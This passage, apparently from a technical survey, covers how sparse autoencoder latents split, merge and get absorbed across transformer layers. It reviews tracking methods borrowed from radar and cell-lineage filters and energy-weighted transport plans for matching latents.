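Suvorikova and colleagues analyze an ideal split, in which several latents share the parent's decoder direction and divide its tokens between them. If child $i$ covers a share $m_i$ of the parent's total squared activation, its activation similarity to the parent is $\sqrt{m_i}$. In an equal split, each child scores 0.71 if there are two, 0.58 if there are three and 0.32 if there are ten. A gate of 0.7 on activation similarity would therefore accept an equal two-way split but reject a three-way one, leaving the parent with no successor. The squared scores add up to 1, so a tracker could look for a group of latents whose squared similarities to the parent add up to close to 1.

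They also model absorption. If the specific latent takes over a share $\varphi$ of the general latent's energy, the old general latent has a similarity of $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$ to the new general latent and $\sqrt{\varphi}$ to the specific one. With a share of 20%, these are 0.89 and 0.45. The tracker would still match the old general latent to the new one, but it would probably not record that the specific latent had taken the other 20% of the energy.

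### Measured rates of absorption

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in an easily checked concept, the first letter of a word. In a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of a linear classifier for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. A tracker with a gate of 0.7 on decoder cosine would not connect the two latents.

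To measure how common this is, they counted the tokens that meet three conditions: the classifier gets the letter right, all the main latents for that letter are inactive, and one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of tokens that the classifier correctly assigns to the letter. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count leaves out cases where the main latent is weakly active or several latents absorb the feature together, so it probably underestimates the problem.

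More recent figures for standard BatchTopK SAEs vary a lot. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 with 40 active latents per token, while Jin and colleagues report about 0.20 with 100. Both figures are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 65,536 latents. The sparser SAEs have the higher rate, which fits the earlier trend, but the two groups also trained on different text.

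Rates like these could make an unchanged feature hard to match across layers. Suppose a general latent fails to fire on 20% of its tokens at each layer, and the tokens missed at one layer are unrelated to those missed at the next. If activation strength is constant, the activation similarity between the two latents is 0.80. It falls to 0.51 if each misses 49%. The similarity would be higher if both latents tended to miss the same tokens, which may well happen because common words are good candidates for their own latents at every layer. First letters may also be unusually prone to absorption, because almost every common word can have its own latent.

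Comparing rates between layers required a different method. The original measure involves removing latents and checking how the model's spelling changes. This stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because attention has by then moved the information about the letter to another token. A later version measures how much each latent contributes to the classifier's direction, which *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes as more consistent across layers. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports scores for Gemma 2 2B of 36% at layer 10, 33% at layer 14, 26% at layer 18 and 24% at layer 22. The published spread is about 20 points at each layer, so the apparent decline could be noise.

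### No single correct level of detail

Leask and colleagues tested whether a large enough dictionary would settle on the model's real features, so that further splits would reflect the model. They compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents at layer 8 of GPT-2, adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. Some latents reduced the error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had been missing. Others increased it because they duplicated information that the smaller SAE already had.

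A decoder cosine of 0.7 separated the two groups reasonably well. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768. One of these, which responds to "make sure", has a cosine of about 0.3 with its nearest counterpart. The other 879 mostly split or recombine what the smaller SAE already covered. Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 for Gemma Scope, so one gate may not suit every model.

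Besides dividing general latents, larger dictionaries can learn latents for combinations of features. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes independently. A small SAE can cover them with six latents, two of which are active on a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and needs only one active latent per object. When a tracker passes from the first dictionary to the second, "blue" splits into three latents, and "blue" and "square" seem to merge into "blue square".

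To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It approximated each of the 49,152 directions as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein became a combination of science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. The sums explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the first SAE's latents are only partly combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues conclude that no width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose the width to suit the task.

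Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues found heavy splitting in transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026). They trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents on a four-layer language model and matched latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller transcoder, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the larger one.

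Bushnaq and colleagues' own method, VPD, gave only 2.7% for the equivalent comparison. VPD divides the model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple pieces. For each input, it marks the pieces the model needs, and the output must stay the same no matter which of the others are removed. This rule discourages splitting, because if VPD replaced one mechanism with ten narrow versions and marked only one as needed, leaving in the other nine would make the output much too large. When the researchers raised the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

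That constant count is better evidence than the 2.7%, because pieces that seldom have one match will seldom have two. VPD pieces from runs with different seeds have an average best cosine of only about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for normally trained transcoders. This low agreement also means that avoiding splits did not lead to a unique decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many different decompositions could be equally faithful to the model.

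### When one general latent replaces several specific ones

In some conditions, sparsity favors the general latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens. They also call it absorption, although here the general latent takes over from the specific ones, the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues described. In their model, each specific feature is a shared parent direction of length one plus a part of its own of length $\alpha$. If $k$ of them are present at once and each active latent costs $\lambda$, specific latents cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent is cheaper when

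$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and two features present, the threshold for the sparsity penalty is 0.5. An SAE with a penalty of 0.4 would keep two specific latents, while one with a penalty of 0.6 would replace them with one general latent. A tracker would therefore report a merge between two layers whose SAEs differ only in this setting. If only one specific feature is ever present at a time, the general latent never gives a lower loss, which is why elephants and cats tend to get separate latents when the dictionary is large enough.

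The formula also shows that two SAEs with identical settings can make different choices. If $\alpha$ falls from 0.5 at layer 12 to 0.4 at layer 13, the threshold drops to 0.32, and SAEs at the two layers would choose differently even with the same penalty of 0.4. In that case, the model has changed only the relative strength of two components and has not combined any features.

Real SAEs roughly follow the formula. In 12 of 16 cases, SAEs trained on artificial data switched within one step of the predicted sparsity setting. In Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues measured how much better a dictionary represents the parent direction of a word family, such as fruit, than the directions for its members. The results followed the predicted order strongly at layers 6 and 11, less so at layer 9, and not at layer 3. The researchers measured the parent direction differently at layers 6 and 11, so the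 strengths at these two layers aren't directly comparable.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, reduce absorption by making it costly. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents in which the first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation by themselves, as must the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

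$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. Their loss also has a small extra term that keeps latents in use.

Suppose the animal latent is among the first 2,048 and the elephant latent is not. On an elephant, the first group can reconstruct $\mathbf{a}$ but not $\mathbf{e}$, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the animal latent does not activate, the error rises to 2, and the elephant latent cannot reduce this error because it belongs to a later group. Nothing prevents absorption when both latents are in the same group.

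With 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the standard SAE, and the information about each first letter was in one latent on average instead of three. In a small model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent SAE had a latent that activated on female words, including the name "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", and a separate latent did. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both the "Lily" latent and a general latent for female words with no such exception.

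The reconstruction is slightly worse, with 70% of the variance explained instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. *SynthSAEBench* shows the same pattern on artificial data with known features, where Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best of five designs but reconstructed the activations poorly.

Bussmann and colleagues also reported large gains for Matryoshka SAEs on two benchmarks that remove latents to erase a concept. That evidence is now weaker, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) finds that scores on both benchmarks can fall as an SAE trains, and recommends against using them. The paper does not evaluate the absorption measure.

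Jin and colleagues reduce absorption without nesting. Their penalty applies to pairs of latents with similar decoder directions and adds up the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares) of each latent's activations over a batch. If one latent is active at strength 1 on 100 tokens, the length is 10. If two latents cover 50 of those tokens each, the lengths add up to 14.1, so splitting the feature increases the penalty. With 100 active latents per token, the penalty lowered the absorption rate from about 0.20 to 0.06 without reducing reconstruction quality. An earlier method that pushes decoder directions apart did almost as well. Jin and colleagues warn that their penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar, which would cause false merges in a tracker.

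With nested dictionaries at every layer, researchers could match the small first groups separately, so that general concepts would be compared with general concepts. But the researcher chooses the group sizes, and a concept could fall in the first group at one layer and the second at the next. The published results are all for single layers.

### Tests that separate the causes

The literature search found no study that rules out the other three causes and shows that the model itself splits a feature between layers. The tests below would make such a study possible, and each rules out a different one of those causes.

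The simplest precaution is to give the SAEs at both layers the same width, sparsity and training text. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, recommends comparing designs at several sparsity levels between 20 and 200 active latents per token, because many scores depend strongly on sparsity. The same advice applies to comparing layers, since a split that appears at only one sparsity level probably comes from the SAEs rather than the network.

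Even with equal settings, SAEs can split a feature at one layer but not at another. Besides the change in relative strength described above, one layer may have fewer other features to represent, which leaves more latents for this one. A better check is to train a wider SAE at the earlier layer. If layer 12 has one latent for animals at a width of 16,000 but separate latents for pets and wild animals at 65,000, the model had already made the distinction by layer 12, and the split at layer 13 came from the dictionary.

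Training SAEs with several seeds shows whether a split is typical of a layer. Suppose ten SAEs are trained at each layer. If the feature is split in nine of them at layer 13 and none at layer 12, something about the activations has probably changed. If it is split in five at layer 13 and four at layer 12, a split between any two of these SAEs is mostly due to chance.

The last test is whether the supposed children affect later layers differently. Chanin and colleagues ran a version of this test on the latent for "short". When they removed the component along the "starts with S" direction from its decoder and repeated their deletion experiment, the latent no longer had a significant effect on spelling, so its earlier effect had come entirely from the general feature. For pets and wild animals, a researcher would remove the shared animal direction from both latents, delete what remains of each,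 and see whether the model's output changes differently.

The choice of output affects which differences an experiment can detect. Zhang and colleagues found that adding either a parent direction or a child direction to the stream of Pythia-160M raised the model's preference for the parent category by the same median amount. An experiment that measured only the word "animal" would therefore miss a real difference between pets and wild animals. Measuring how the model completes a sentence about where the animal sleeps could reveal that difference.

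| Cause of the split | Wider SAE at the earlier layer | Several seeds at the later layer | Downstream effects without the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model computes something new | Lacks the specific latents | Most show the split | Differ between the specific latents |
| The later dictionary is finer | Has the specific latents | Depends on width and sparsity | May differ, if the division follows a distinction that the model already uses |
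| Absorption | Has the specific latents, and the general latent may have gaps too | The gaps may move, but a classifier for the general concept still works inside them | Little remains on tasks that need only the general concept |
| Several dimensions | Covers the same plane with more latents | The cuts move, but the plane does not | Change gradually with position in the plane |

These are expected results, not published ones, and the first column has an important exception. Information about which word the model has just read is in the stream from the first layer, so a wide enough SAE could have a latent for elephants at any depth. For distinctions between words, we can therefore learn little from a missing latent at layer 12, and the downstream test matters more. Distinctions that depend on context, such as whether "elephant" refers to a zoo animal or is used as a metaphor, are more likely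 to be features that a layer has newly computed.

A check that takes less computation uses only the SAEs' outputs. It compares the sum of the old latents' contributions to the reconstruction at layer 12 with the sum of the new latents' contributions at layer 13, on the same token and after correcting for the drift that features share. For the elephant, two separate latents contribute $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{e}$, and the absorbing latent contributes $1.41 \times (\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{e})/\sqrt{2}$, which is the same vector. The sums should also agree if one dictionary is finer than the other, or if the two divide a circle at different points. If the model has computed something new, the second sum should contain a component that the first lacks. Both groups of latents must be complete, since leaving out the elephant latent at layer 12 would make $\mathbf{e}$ look new at layer 13. The check also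 cannot detect anything in the part of the activation that the SAEs fail to reconstruct, which was 28–30% of the variance in the SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues.

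## Representing splits and merges in a tracker

The assignment methods described earlier match each track to at most one detection and each detection to at most one track. Some trackers relax this rule by keeping the set of objects fixed and letting detections split and merge, as when a radar shows two aircraft as one dot. Others let the objects themselves divide, as cells do. For layers, the right choice depends on what caused the split. A finer dictionary, absorption, and cutting a continuous feature at new points all change the detections but not the model's features, so a new object is necessary only when a layer computes something new.

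### Detections that split and merge

Most trackers assume that a sensor can always tell two objects apart. Beard, Vo and Vo (2015), in *Bayesian multi-target tracking with merged measurements using labelled random finite sets*, note that when detections merge, such trackers often end tracks too early. The merged detection goes to one track, and the other track records a miss. Beard and colleagues built a filter that allows for merging and tested it in simulations of a sensor that measures only the direction of each object. They say that modeling merges often takes too much computation to be feasible.

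*Split and merge data association filter for dense multi-target tracking* (Genovesio and Olivo-Marin, 2004) presents an algorithm that repeatedly splits and merges the real detections to create "virtual" ones that fit the forecasts as well as possible, then chooses the most probable joint assignment. The paper reports satisfactory preliminary results on microscope images of densely packed moving objects. Applied to layers, the method risks hiding a real change in the model, because the tracker can rearrange latents until they agree with its forecasts.

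A more general approach is to drop the one-to-one rule. Khan and Balch's *Multitarget Tracking with Split and Merged Measurements* does this in a multiple hypothesis tracker. A later paper by Khan, Balch and Dellaert, *MCMC Data Association and Sparse Factorization Updating for Real Time Multitarget Tracking* (2006), allows any set of links between objects and detections. Two tracks and two candidates then have $2^4 = 16$ possible sets of links, compared with 7 joint assignments under the one-to-one rule. With ten of each, there are about $10^{30}$ sets of links, compared with 234 million joint assignments.

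The tracker cannot list that many sets of links, so it samples them. It starts from a plausible set, adds or removes one link at random, and keeps or rejects the change depending on how well the new set fits the detections. The computation for each change grows with the square of the number of objects close enough to interact, not the square of the total number of objects.

Khan and colleagues tested the tracker on a video of 20 ants, in which five or more sometimes crowded together, and on laser scans of five people who bumped into one another. In the laser test, a human observer counted 164 times when a person disappeared from the data for several scans, and the tracker failed 15 times. The tracker assumes a fixed number of objects, so it handles split and merged detections but cannot represent an object that divides.

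Khan and colleagues assume that a merged detection lies midway between its objects. The elephant latent from the earlier example fits this assumption because its direction is the average of the animal and elephant directions, rescaled to length one, and has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Real absorption can be much less even, as with the latent for "short", which had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S". A tracker for latents would therefore need to estimate the proportions of the mixture instead of assuming they are equal.

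### Objects that produce new objects

A random finite set is a set whose size and members' states are both random. Filters based on it treat the whole collection of objects as one unknown, so a single probability calculation covers objects appearing, disappearing and dividing. *Spawning Models for the CPHD Filter* (Bryant, Delande and colleagues, 2015) added spawning, in which an existing object produces a new one, to a filter that estimates the number of objects and their locations. In a simulation where two parents produced five objects between them, the versions with spawning were more accurate than one in which new objects appear independently of existing ones.

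That filter does not record which parent produced which object. Bryant, Vo and colleagues (2017) store this information in the labels in *A Generalized Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filter with Object Spawning*. An object born at time 1 with index 2 has the label (1, 2). If it spawns an object at time 5, the new object's label is (1, 2, 5, 1), which is the parent's label followed by the time and an index. The same scheme would work for a network, with layers in place of times. The 17th feature starting at layer 4 would be (4, 17), and its first child at layer 13 would be (4, 17, 13, 1).

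The filter keeps a weighted list of hypotheses. Each one specifies which labeled objects exist and which detection belongs to each object. In the simulation, every object has a 1% chance of spawning at each step. A hypothesis with a spawning event therefore starts with a log weight $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ lower than one without it, and the new object's detections have to offset that gap. This penalty keeps the filter from adding a child object for every stray detection.

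Bryant and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times, with six spontaneous births, six spawning events, a detection probability of 0.88 and an average of 66 false alarms per scan. The filter usually recovered the right ancestry, but they describe several errors:

- In two runs, the filter missed one of the spawning events.
- In one run, it lost a track and later restarted it as the child of a different object.
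- In one run, a parent's track took over its child's path, so the grandchild's label skipped a generation.

They attribute these errors to missed detections of the parent, the child or both. Ancestry errors would probably be more common between layers, where detection is worse. A sensor with a detection probability of 0.88 detects both parent and child at the same step 77% of the time, compared with 42% at the rough estimate of 0.65 for SAEs. The simulation also gave the filter information that nobody has for a network, namely the three regions where births occur and the fact that new objects appear about 70 meters from their parents.

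Spawning increases the amount of computation. If every track can have one child per step, the number of possible objects roughly doubles. The standard filter's computation grows with the square of the number of tracks it considers, so that part of the computation roughly quadruples. The exact solution also loses its simple form because the positions of a parent and its child are related. Bryant and colleagues replace it with an approximation that preserves the correct probabilities for the number of objects and the correct expected density of objects at each position.

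*A Merge/Split Algorithm for Multitarget Tracking Using Generalized Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filters* (2019) limits computation by keeping separate hypotheses for groups of tracks that share no candidate detections. If a detection could belong to tracks in two groups, the algorithm combines the groups, then separates them again once they are nearly independent. The "merge" and "split" in the title refer to these groups of hypotheses, and the algorithm does not model dividing objects.

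### Cell lineages and features with two parents

Cell trackers have to account for cell division. *Tracking Cells and their Lineages via Labeled Random Finite Sets* (2021) lets each cell produce at most two daughters at a time and gives both new labels. Its division model also takes the cells' appearance into account. The result is a lineage tree in which each daughter has one parent.

The limit of two children per split makes sense for cells but not for latents, since one general latent can split into dozens of specific ones. Appearance applies better to latents, where it corresponds to the activation pattern. After an ideal split, the children's patterns don't overlap and together make up the parent's.

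Both the cell model and the spawning filter assume that each parent produces its offspring independently of other parents. A layer breaks this assumption when it combines two features, for example "request" and "dangerous chemical", into a feature for dangerous requests. The new feature depends on both, but its label can record only one parent. A tracker for layers therefore needs a graph in which a feature can have several parents.

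Stecher and colleagues built such a graph across four layers of each Pythia model. They linked an earlier latent to a later one if the earlier latent was active on a large enough share of the later one's tokens, the two were active together more than twice as often as expected by chance, and the link appeared in at least 80% of random resamples of the data. A latent can have more than one parent. A link shows only that the two latents are active on overlapping tokens. A deletion experiment would be needed to confirm that the earlier one contributes to the later one.

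### The energy-weighted transport plan

A link that is either present or absent cannot record the proportions in which a latent splits. Suvorikova and colleagues measure these proportions directly. They define a latent's energy as its average squared activation, $w_j = \mathbb{E}[h_j^2]$, and divide by the total so that each dictionary's energies add up to 1. Let $a_j$ be the resulting weights in the old dictionary and $b_k$ those in the new one. A transport plan $P$ is a table whose entry $P_{jk}$ is the amount of energy that goes from old latent $j$ to new latent $k$. Row $j$ must add up to $a_j$ and column $k$ to $b_k$.

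Many tables satisfy these conditions. Suvorikova and colleagues choose the one that minimizes

$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, ab^\top), \qquad c_{jk} = 2\,(1 - \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k))$$

The cost $c_{jk}$ is 0 for latents with identical activation patterns and 2 for latents that are never active together. The second term measures how far $P$ is from spreading every latent's energy over the whole new dictionary in proportion to $b$. With this term, the best plan is unique and easy to compute by rescaling the rows and columns in turn until both have the right sums. A large $\varepsilon$ also blurs the plan. Comparing a dictionary with itself measures this blur, because without it each latent would send all its energy to itself.

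The transported fraction $T_{jk} = P_{jk}/a_j$ is the share of the old latent's energy that goes to latent $k$. Dividing by $b_k$ instead gives the share of the new latent's energy that comes from latent $j$. A tracker needs both:

| Pattern | Where the old latent's energy goes | Where the new latent's energy comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Nearly all to one new latent | Nearly all from one old latent |
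| Split | Divided among several new latents | Nearly all from the same old latent |
| Merge | Nearly all to one new latent | Divided among several old latents |
| A circular feature cut halfway between the old cuts | Half to each of two neighbors | Half from each of two neighbors |

Suvorikova and colleagues compared two latents from SAEs trained with different seeds on a small model of children's stories. Both latents respond most to "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99% of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this made up only about 55% of the second latent's energy. By the table's criteria, the first latent looks like part of a merge. But both SAEs read the same layer, so the model did not merge any features between them.

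#### A split

In the ideal split described earlier, each child's activation similarity to the parent is the square root of its share of the parent's energy. If no other latents are involved, the transported fraction equals that share.

If the children hold 70% and 30% of the energy, their similarities to the parent are $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$ and $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$. A tracker with a threshold of 0.7 keeps the larger child and loses the smaller. If the latent splits evenly into four, each child has a similarity of $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$, so the tracker ends the track although nothing has been lost. The transported fractions, 70% and 30% in the first case and 25% for each child in the second, add up to 100% in both.

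The fractions can also be multiplied along a chain. If the 70% child splits evenly at the next layer, the original latent's energy is divided 35%, 35% and 30%. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that for nested splits like this one, chaining two plans gives the same result as comparing the first and last dictionaries directly. The two results match exactly without the blurring term and almost exactly when $\varepsilon$ is small.

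The shares depend on the text. In the children's-story model, Suvorikova and colleagues found that 91 of the 120 transported fractions they tested differed significantly between stories about animals and stories about families. A latent that splits 70/30 on web text could split 20/80 on refusals, so researchers should measure the shares on text that contains the concept they care about. They also need enough of that text. The confidence intervals were accurate in an ordinary simulation but much too narrow when a few rare documents had a large effect on the estimate, which could easily happen with refusals.

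#### Absorption

For absorption, take the animal and elephant latents again. Suppose elephants account for 20% of the animal tokens, and every feature has strength 1 when present. At layer 12, the animal latent has an energy of 1 per animal token and the elephant latent 0.2. At layer 13, the elephant latent has absorbed the animal direction. The animal latent now has 0.8, and the absorbing latent has $1.41^2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. The total is 1.2 at both layers. The best plan without the blurring term is:

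| | New animal latent | Absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|
| Old animal latent | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Old elephant latent | 0 | 0.2 |

The old animal latent sends 20% of its energy to the absorbing latent, exactly the share that the absorbing latent took over. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the two match whenever the features keep a constant ratio of strengths on the tokens they share and no other latents are involved. In a full dictionary, other latents can also receive some of this energy, so the fraction is an estimate of the share taken over.

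The result also depends on using activation similarity. If the general and specific features push the output in opposite directions, using causal similarity instead can make a different plan optimal, in which case the fraction no longer equals the absorbed share.

#### Applying the plan between layers

The plan's costs carry over to different layers because they use activation similarity, which needs no motion model. The energies are harder to carry over.

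Suppose a model has two features with half the energy each, and layer 13 doubles the strength of the first while leaving the second alone. The first now has four times its old energy, so the shares become 80% and 20%. The plan must still move all the energy, but the second feature's latent can receive only 20 of the feature's original 50 percentage points, so the other 30 go to the first feature's latent. A tracker would record that the first feature had absorbed 60% of the second, although the second had not changed.

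New and vanishing features cause the same error, since a plan with fixed row and column sums cannot represent births and deaths. Unbalanced transport lets the sums differ from $a$ and $b$ but penalizes the difference. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that small errors in the transport costs change the unbalanced plan only slightly. Unbalanced transport is the safer choice for layers, but a researcher would have to set the size of the penalty, which determines how readily the tracker reports a birth or death instead of a split.

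Chaining plans can also give wrong fractions when latents merge and then split again. Suppose layer 14 goes back to separate animal and elephant latents. A direct comparison of layers 12 and 14 shows no change, but the chained plan sends 50% of the old elephant latent's energy to the new animal latent. This happens because the energies mix in the absorbing latent at layer 13, and the plan doesn't record which part came from which latent. The proof for nested splits doesn't cover merges, so a tracker should check chained fractions against direct comparisons over two or three layers.

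### Four failures and their repairs

The way a tracker matches latents determines what kind of error a split or merge produces. Absorption causes trouble for every matching method.

#### One-to-one assignment

After a 70/30 split, one-to-one assignment continues the track with the larger child and starts a new track for the smaller one. After an even four-way split, it ends the track and starts four new ones. Stecher and colleagues, who match latents between checkpoints this way, count unmatched latents as births and deaths. In the four-way split, each child's correlation with the parent would fall just below their threshold of 0.5, because Pearson correlation subtracts each latent's average activation.

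The error is worse when the algorithm must match every latent, as in SAE Match. Suppose latent X splits in two, while the next SAE misses the feature of latent Y. There are still as many new latents as old ones, so the algorithm can match Y to the spare child of X. Y's track then continues with part of X's feature, which is an identity switch.

A possible split appears as a birth at the same layer as a death or a sudden narrowing of another track. To check for one, a researcher can test whether an old latent was active on nearly all the tokens of the apparently new latent, then add up the activations of the suspected children and compare the sum with the parent's activation. In the 70/30 example, the similarity rises from 0.84 for the larger child alone to 1.00 for both. Adding an unrelated latent with 30% of the parent's energy to the pair lowers it to 0.88. This comparison is safer than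 adding up squared similarities, because the total of squared similarities can never fall when the group gains another latent.

A tracker could handle splits by letting a track continue as a group. It would keep the split as a hypothesis alongside the ordinary one-to-one match, with a penalty like the one for spawning a new track. The penalty should be smaller than 4.6 if splits are common, and a researcher could estimate how common they are by comparing SAEs with different seeds or widths at the same layer.

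#### Many-to-one matching

Laptev and colleagues give each latent one predecessor, so their graphs can show a split but not a merge. If a latent draws 55% of its energy from one predecessor and 45% from another, the graph keeps the first link and drops the second, even though the two activation similarities are close (0.74 and 0.67).

The dropped predecessor then appears to end. If its label was "refusal" and the kept predecessor's was "violence", the merged latent inherits only "violence", and a developer looking for refusal at later layers would find nothing. Beard and colleagues describe this early ending in trackers that ignore merging.

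Matching forward as well as backward provides a simple check for merges. If an old latent's best successor has a different best predecessor, the two old latents may have merged. The successor's column in the transport plan then shows how much each predecessor contributed. The tracker can keep both tracks and let them share the successor latent, as trackers for merged detections do. If the features separate again at a later layer, the tracker can compare the new latents with those from before the merge, which still have separate activation patterns.

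#### Top-k matching

Matching each latent to its $k$ most similar counterparts avoids both problems. Laptev and colleagues define this version but focus on $k = 1$. With $k = 2$, a track can branch into $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ paths in 14 layers, as many as there are latents in a narrow Gemma Scope dictionary. With $k = 5$, it can reach nearly that many in six layers. Many paths will meet, but a track that includes a large part of the dictionary no longer identifies a particular concept.

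Their definition also has no similarity threshold above zero. In a 2,304-dimensional stream, the closest of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about 0.08 with any given latent, so a latent with no real counterpart would still receive $k$ links of about that strength.

Thresholds alone may not stop the spread. The graph of Stecher and colleagues has three filters, yet links from just 51 persistent latents reached 64% of all active latents in Pythia-160M. They interpret this as a sign that the 51 latents organize the rest of the network. They may be right, but we can't infer much about what any one latent means from its membership in such a large group.

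The symptom is a track that contains more latents at each layer. Plotting the number of latents against depth shows this growth, and running the same rule on random directions shows how much to expect by chance. Extra links are not always mistakes, though. For predecessors in the MLP and attention outputs, Laptev and colleagues found that removing a random one of the top five worked about as well as removing the best match.

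Transported fractions can fix this because they divide a track's energy among its branches instead of copying the whole track to each. A tracker can multiply the fractions along each path, add the products for paths that meet at the same latent, and drop every latent that holds less than, say, 5% of the original energy. The track then keeps at most 20 latents per layer, however many layers it crosses.

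#### Absorption

Absorption is the hardest of these failures to notice because the track still looks normal. In the elephant example, the old and new animal latents have a similarity of 0.89, so the tracker records a hit and the track score rises. The new latent's description still mentions animals, but the latent doesn't activate on any elephant. If a refusal latent similarly stops activating on all refusals about weapons, a monitor that reads it will miss those refusals.

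The loss can also accumulate without any single link looking weak. If each layer's SAE absorbs 20% of what remains, every link has a similarity of 0.89, but after five layers the latent covers only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the original energy. If every SAE absorbs the same 20% of tokens, coverage stays at 80%. Comparing the last latent directly with the original one distinguishes these cases, because the similarity would be 0.57 in the first case and 0.89 in the second.

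A researcher can find the silent cases by listing the tokens on which the old latent was active and the new one is not. If one other latent is active on most of these tokens, absorption is the likely cause. If no other latent is, the new SAE may fail to capture the feature on those tokens, or the model may have stopped representing it there.

The repair is to add the absorbing latents to the track and count only the part of each that lies along the general direction $\mathbf{d}$:

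$$\text{strength} = \sum_{k \in \text{group}} h_k \cos(\mathbf{d}_k, \mathbf{d})$$

On a cat, the animal latent contributes $1 \times 1 = 1$. On an elephant, the absorbing latent contributes $1.41 \times 0.71 = 1$, so the group responds equally to both. Adding the absorbing latent's full activation instead would make the group's response to every elephant 41% larger than its response to a cat. To use this method between layers, the tracker would first have to correct $\mathbf{d}$ for drift.

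Extending the sum to every latent in the dictionary gives the projection of the SAE's reconstruction onto $\mathbf{d}$, apart from a constant. A monitor could then skip the SAE and project the activation itself, which also picks up anything the SAE fails to reconstruct. But unrelated latents with a small component along $\mathbf{d}$ add noise, which the sum over the group excludes.

### Tracking a group or a subspace

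Several of these repairs replace a latent with a group, so the tracker needs a rule for choosing the group's members. It can look for blocks in the transport plan, which are sets of old and new latents that exchange almost all their energy with each other. The two animal and two elephant latents form such a block.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove a bound that helps check a block. If a group has 3% of the energy at layer 12 and 5% at layer 13, any balanced plan must bring in at least 2 percentage points from outside the group. Either the group at layer 12 is missing members, or the feature has become stronger relative to the others. Measuring the strength of a contrast direction for the same concept at both layers could help determine which.

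For a continuous feature, listing the members is less useful. In the earlier example, time of day lies on a circle divided among eight latents per layer, and the cuts shift by half a step from one layer to the next. Each latent's energy is split equally between two neighboring latents in the next layer, so it spreads further around the circle at every layer until all eight hold some of it. The tracker would be right to keep the eight as one group, but the natural position for the track is the plane that contains them.

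To measure how well the plane continues into the next layer, a tracker can use the same projection that Gerasimov and colleagues used for unstable latents. Chance agreement was a serious problem for their region, which filled more than half of GPT-2's residual stream, but it is negligible for a plane in Gemma 2 2B, where a random plane captures on average only $2/2304 \approx 0.09\%$ of a vector's squared length. Drift matters more, because if every direction in the plane rotates out of it to a cosine of 0.89 with its old position over one layer, the old plane captures only 79% of the new directions' squared length.

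A drawback of a group or subspace track is that its label applies only to the set as a whole. If "refusal" becomes a group of ten latents, a developer can monitor all ten but cannot conclude that each one means refusal. The tracker should keep a separate history for each member, so that a researcher can still follow one that later turns out to have its own effect on the output.

The literature search found tests of most of these ideas in other settings, but very few between layers.

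| Idea | Where researchers have tested it | Test between layers |
|---|---|---|
| Detections that split and merge | Simulations, microscope images, ants and people | None found |
| Spawning with ancestry in the labels | Simulated objects | None found |
| Links based on shared tokens, with several parents | Four layers each of two Pythia models | Yes, but not as a test of whether a feature kept its identity |
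| Balanced transport plan | SAEs with different seeds at one location | None found |
| Unbalanced transport plan | A proof of stability | None found |
| Dropping branches with little energy | None found | None found |
| Reading a group along one direction | None found | None found |
| Tracking a subspace | Unstable latents from different seeds at one layer of GPT-2 | None found |

SAEs of different widths at the same layer would make a good first test for the group-based repairs. Any split between them comes from the dictionaries, so a working tracker should report one continuing group and no births. Researchers could then apply the same settings to neighboring layers.

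## Shared dictionaries that avoid matching altogether

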